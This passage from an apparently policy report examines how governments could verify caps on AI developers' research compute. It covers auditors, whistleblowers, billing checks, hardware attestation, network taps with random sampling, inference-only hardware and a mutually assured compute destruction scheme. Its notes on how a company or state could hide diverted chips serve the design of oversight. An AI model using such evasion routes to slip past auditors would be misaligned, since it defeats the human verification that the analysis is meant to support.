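| Billing reconciliation | Only if its margin of error is well below 7 percent | About a month | Low; auditors need totals, not conversations |
| Attestation of workloads | Not by itself, if both uses run the same model | Almost at once | Very low |
| Network taps with random checks | Yes, if the checks can recognise research | Days | A small sample, examined in a sealed facility |
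| Inference-only hardware | No | Does not apply | None |

### Auditors and whistleblowers

AI Futures Project would put auditors inside each company with the access of a privileged employee. The auditors could read records of which team started each job and ask staff what the job was for. This would help them tell a research agent from a bank's coding agent.

Something close to this already exists. AI Futures Project notes that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has had employee-level access at Anthropic. But it cites METR's work as an example of risk assessment, which is a different task from measuring compute shares. Auditors checking a 5 percent limit would need software to add up all of a company's computing jobs, and they would depend on the company to record those jobs accurately. AI Futures Project recommends choosing and vetting individual auditors in advance, and working out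 what access they need.

AI systems could review some of the confidential records. An auditor can shut down an AI system and erase its memory after it reports its findings, so that it doesn't retain what it read.

If the government were willing to impose harsh penalties, AI Futures Project thinks that interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to verify the shares, though it would prefer auditors as well. The penalties would have to be large. Five percent of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026 cost about $450 million. If a company expected a one-in-five chance that an employee would report a diversion of that size, the fine would have to exceed about $2.2 billion to deter it. The fine would have to be higher if the research was worth more than the chips cost.

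An employee may know that a research team is using customer chips without knowing whether the total is 5 percent of the fleet or 10. Whistleblowers are therefore better at telling auditors where to look than at measuring how much of the fleet is being used this way. They may also become less useful as AI agents take over more of the research, because fewer people will see what each chip is doing.

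### Bills, signed software and network taps

An auditor could use billing records to check how much capacity a developer uses to serve customers, which would require little new technology. The auditor would count the tokens the developer delivered to outside accounts in a month, then estimate how many chips it needed to produce them. If the developer reported 70 units of customer use but the auditor estimated only 65, the developer would have to explain the other 5.

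The auditor would have to count tokens rather than dollars, because free users pay nothing and prices vary. The estimate would also have to be accurate to within a few percent, which is difficult when a chip can produce only half of its predicted output, as one did in Li's comparison. The auditor would therefore need to measure output on the developer's machines, and repeat the measurement whenever the developer introduced a new model or a more efficient way of running one. Through reconciliation, the auditor could find a large discrepancy fairly easily, but might miss 5 units.

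Attestation is more precise but narrower in scope. A chip with a trusted execution environment, a protected area that shields a program from the rest of the machine, can issue a signed statement of which software is running there. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes the present tools as a patchwork and proposes extending them to a whole data centre and adding access controls and security cameras that outsiders could check.

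Such a system could confirm that a chip was running the public version of a model, but not who was sending it requests. If the signed software also included the gateway that checks which account sent each request, an auditor could confirm that the chips accepted work only from registered outside accounts, without reading the requests. AI Futures Project thinks that attestation would be hard for companies to falsify and could make a domestic rule more robust.

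Network taps, which are devices that copy or measure the traffic on a data cable, collect more evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a design in which taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The auditor can later demand the data behind particular fingerprints, and the company must send that data to a facility that checks it without exposing its contents. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on the same approach, the company keeps the original data, which contains business secrets and customers' information, and gives the auditor only the signed fingerprints.

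Random checks can find a small diversion with few samples. Suppose 5 of the 70 customer units are being used for research, and the auditor picks pieces of work at random in proportion to the compute they used. Each pick has about a 7 percent chance of being research. The chance that n picks all miss it is (65/70)ⁿ, which falls below 1 percent at 63 picks. If the auditor recognises research only half the time, 127 picks are needed.

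Some honest customers also do work that looks like AI research, which complicates the audit. If 2 percent of genuine customer work looked that way, 63 picks would usually include at least one false alarm. With 1,000 picks, the difference would be clear, because the auditor would expect about 20 suspicious pieces at an honest company and about 90 at one that had diverted 5 units. The auditor could then trace the suspicious pieces to the accounts that sent them. Those 1,000 pieces would still be a tiny fraction of a large developer's traffic, so no one would ever examine most customers' data.

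MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that would use taps and random checks to distinguish inference from training, and to confirm that a company ran only approved models and did not use them for forbidden purposes. An exemption for customers needs that confirmation. The system would run its checks on computers with no outside connection. It might later use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a claim about its data without revealing the data, if they mature.

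Taps are not ready yet. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unresolved questions, including whether the light signal in an optical cable needs amplifying after a tap splits it, and whether manufacturers can make enough secure taps in time. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) puts the necessary monitoring technology one to two years away. A summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, puts verification at perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site.

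The running costs could be much higher. Some designs check a record by running the same computation again and comparing the results, but the same model can give slightly different results each time. A commenter on the version of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* posted to the forum LessWrong argues that making every program on a fleet exactly repeatable would require enormous re-engineering and slow most work, including harmless work. With even a 5 percent slowdown, the developer in the example would lose 3.5 of its 70 customer units.

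### Hardware that allows only inference

A government could also alter data centres so that they can serve models but not train large ones. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* explains that this could work because large-scale training needs much more traffic between chips than inference does.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes replacing the cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with connections that carry about 100 megabytes a second. Sending one terabyte between racks would then take almost three hours instead of 2.5 seconds. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes dividing a data centre into "pods", each with just enough memory and bandwidth to serve models up to a fixed maximum size. Lucid Computing sells verification technology, so it has an interest in the idea's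 success.

A research agent would run well on either design, so the hardware would neither prevent nor record a developer moving 5 units from customers to research agents. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) claims that outsiders can verify the split of compute between training and inference today or in the near future. That would not be enough to verify an exemption for customers, which depends on the split within inference between customers and research agents.

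Altering the hardware would still make the commercial reserve less useful to a developer that broke the rule, because the altered chips could not handle a large training run. Auditors could then watch the few sites that still had fast connections much more closely.

Most customers who send and receive text would notice little change. Firms that rent chips to train their own models or run large scientific simulations would have to go elsewhere, so the owner would have fewer possible tenants. The loss would be greater at a site built for maximum security. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* finds that such sites are feasible with proven technology, but that their fixed software and limited connections restrict their general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials.

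### Separate operators, fixed ceilings and gradual release

A regulator would have less to monitor if the developer did not control the customer chips. The law could require an independent company to run the chips and pay the developer a fee for its models, much as cloud providers already do when they host models. Moving 5 units to research would then require a sale between the two companies, with a contract and an invoice on each side. Either the operator could do no frontier research of its own, which would rule out Google, or the rule would have to limit the operator's research too.

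The chips would keep most of their commercial value, since the operator could still serve customers and sell spare hours at night to other firms. But they would be worth less to the developer, which would have to share its profits and give up the option to use the chips for research once the cap ended, so it might resist separation more than it would resist auditors.

An absolute ceiling of 5 units would keep research from growing with the fleet, but the ceiling would become harder to enforce by checking customer work as the fleet grew. If the fleet quadruples in a year and customers still use 70 percent of it, another 5 units diverted to research would be less than 2 percent of the customer total. An auditor would then need 256 random picks instead of 63 to have a 99 percent chance of finding the diversion, and about 1,030 after a second year of the same growth. That is still manageable,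 but false alarms from honest customers would be a much bigger problem, because their genuine research-like work could easily exceed the diverted 5 units.

The regulator could avoid part of this problem by confining research to one declared site with 5 units of chips and equipping the rest of the fleet only for inference. Inspectors would count the chips at the research site and use the random checks elsewhere to look for research agents. A fixed ceiling on research chips would not reduce today's customer capacity, but it would make new chips less valuable to the developer, because revenue from customers would have to cover their full cost.

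When a cap ends, the regulator can gradually raise the share of compute that a developer may use for research. Adding the same number of percentage points each month would cause the largest proportional jump at the start. If a developer went from 5 percent to 66 percent in twelve equal steps, the first step would double its research compute and the last would add only 8 percent. Raising the share by 24 percent a month would spread the acceleration evenly. But if the developer's fleet was also quadrupling each year, research compute would grow by about 39 percent a month, so the regulator would do better to set the schedule in units of compute.

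The notice would give customers time to renegotiate contracts or find other suppliers before the developer withdrew capacity, and the developer could keep selling the capacity it could not yet use for research. But a release schedule only works while the government can enforce it, so it has no effect if a court strikes down the rule or one side abandons an international agreement.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

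AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes a remedy for that case. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and the world "intentionally enters a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". Each country could destroy the other's AI data centres if the other broke the agreement.

The threat is meant to deal with the "dry tinder" of compute that builds up while a deal holds. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if countries began racing again, they might have ten or a hundred times as much compute as before. If a deal collapses, he wants everyone to return roughly to where they started, which means destroying the data centres built after the deal began.

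Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes the arrangement, in which the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and the chips there would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China's data centres would be in Canada and would depend on messages from the United States. If either country detected a violation, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the other's sites. Each country would also keep some chips in storage, matching what it had before the deal, that were not subject to this threat.

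Forethought calculates that the stock of compute in AI 2040's scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It cites AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion, the runaway loop of AI improving AI, about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and roughly a day in 2040. Under Gan's square-root assumption, the speedup would be smaller, tenfold in 2033 and a hundredfold in 2040, but still very dangerous if such a loop is possible at all.

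Forethought doubts that the threat would work. A few days' delay in detecting a violation could be too long if the explosion lasted only days. More importantly, a country that carried out the threat would lose its own data centres in return. If the United States broke the deal, China would have to choose between certain economic ruin and joining the race, and Forethought fears it would join the race. Fear of retaliation, which stops countries from attacking under nuclear deterrence, would here stop them from enforcing the agreement. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan describes monitoring and destruction in detail but has almost nothing on how the parties would make decisions.

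Under this arrangement, data centres could serve customers at full capacity while the deal held, but could suddenly become worthless if it collapsed. Investors who put the chance of destruction at 3 percent a year would see about a one-in-four chance of losing a new site within ten years. Lenders would want higher interest to cover that risk, and customers would pay part of the extra interest through higher prices. Businesses would also need a way to keep operating if they lost their AI services.

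Forethought leans towards stopping the growth of the reserve instead, by banning new data centres and chip factories and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. A government could later allow more chips if that proved safer, but nobody would willingly destroy valuable chips. The ban would make existing capacity more valuable and leave chip makers with very little to sell. Forethought acknowledges that progress through larger models is probably safer, because their reasoning can stay in a form that people can read, and that software secrets are more likely than chips to leak to hidden projects.

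### Companies at home and states abroad

AI Futures Project believes that embedded auditors, backed by government enforcement, should be sufficient for a domestic rule, because a company cannot ignore the fines or stop its employees from going to the authorities. The group also thinks that bribing officials to overlook a breach of a compute-share rule would be easier to catch than corruption in risk assessments, because the breach is a matter of record rather than judgement.

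Nobody appears to have published a direct test of that belief, but there are doubts about how soon auditors could be ready. AI Futures Project's stopgap, a temporary order to use all compute for customers, would need little preparation. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that their own approach would be "impossible to implement" without preparation now, partly because it depends on first setting thresholds for dangerous research. A permanent 5 percent limit is closer to their approach than to the stopgap, since auditors would have to recognise research.

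It is also unclear whether the government has the legal authority to impose auditors. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats the United States as if a president could command it, although private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress makes the laws and courts protect property. The objection concerns the larger international plan, but compulsory auditors would raise some of the same issues. AI Futures Project itself says a government agency with the power to compel audits might need an act of Congress.

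An international agreement requires much stronger evidence. A government that feared losing a military advantage would have more reason to divert capacity than a company trying to beat a competitor. It would also control the police and the courts, so whistleblowers could hardly rely on it to protect them. AI Futures Project therefore wants hardware-based checks, such as network taps, before an international agreement relies on compute shares. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips and would later rely more on tamper-resistant mechanisms built into them.

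Some chips would escape monitoring. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate by AI Futures Project that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. In a country that allowed 5 percent of its compute for capability research, the missing 1.5 percent would add almost a third to the permitted amount. AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project of that size would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, so the gap matters more the longer an agreement lasts.

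Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects what it describes as one of the most common objections to the plan, the fear that monitoring would create a "global panopticon". Customers' conversations would stay private because the plan's openness requirement covers research, not the data centres that serve the public.

Customers have their own reason to want these tools ready before a pause. AI Futures Project expects that if governments agreed to a pause before they could verify it, each country might temporarily have to shut down most of its AI chips, including those serving the public. If inference-only hardware were already in place, existing services could continue, as they do in the 2029 pause imagined in *AI 2040*.
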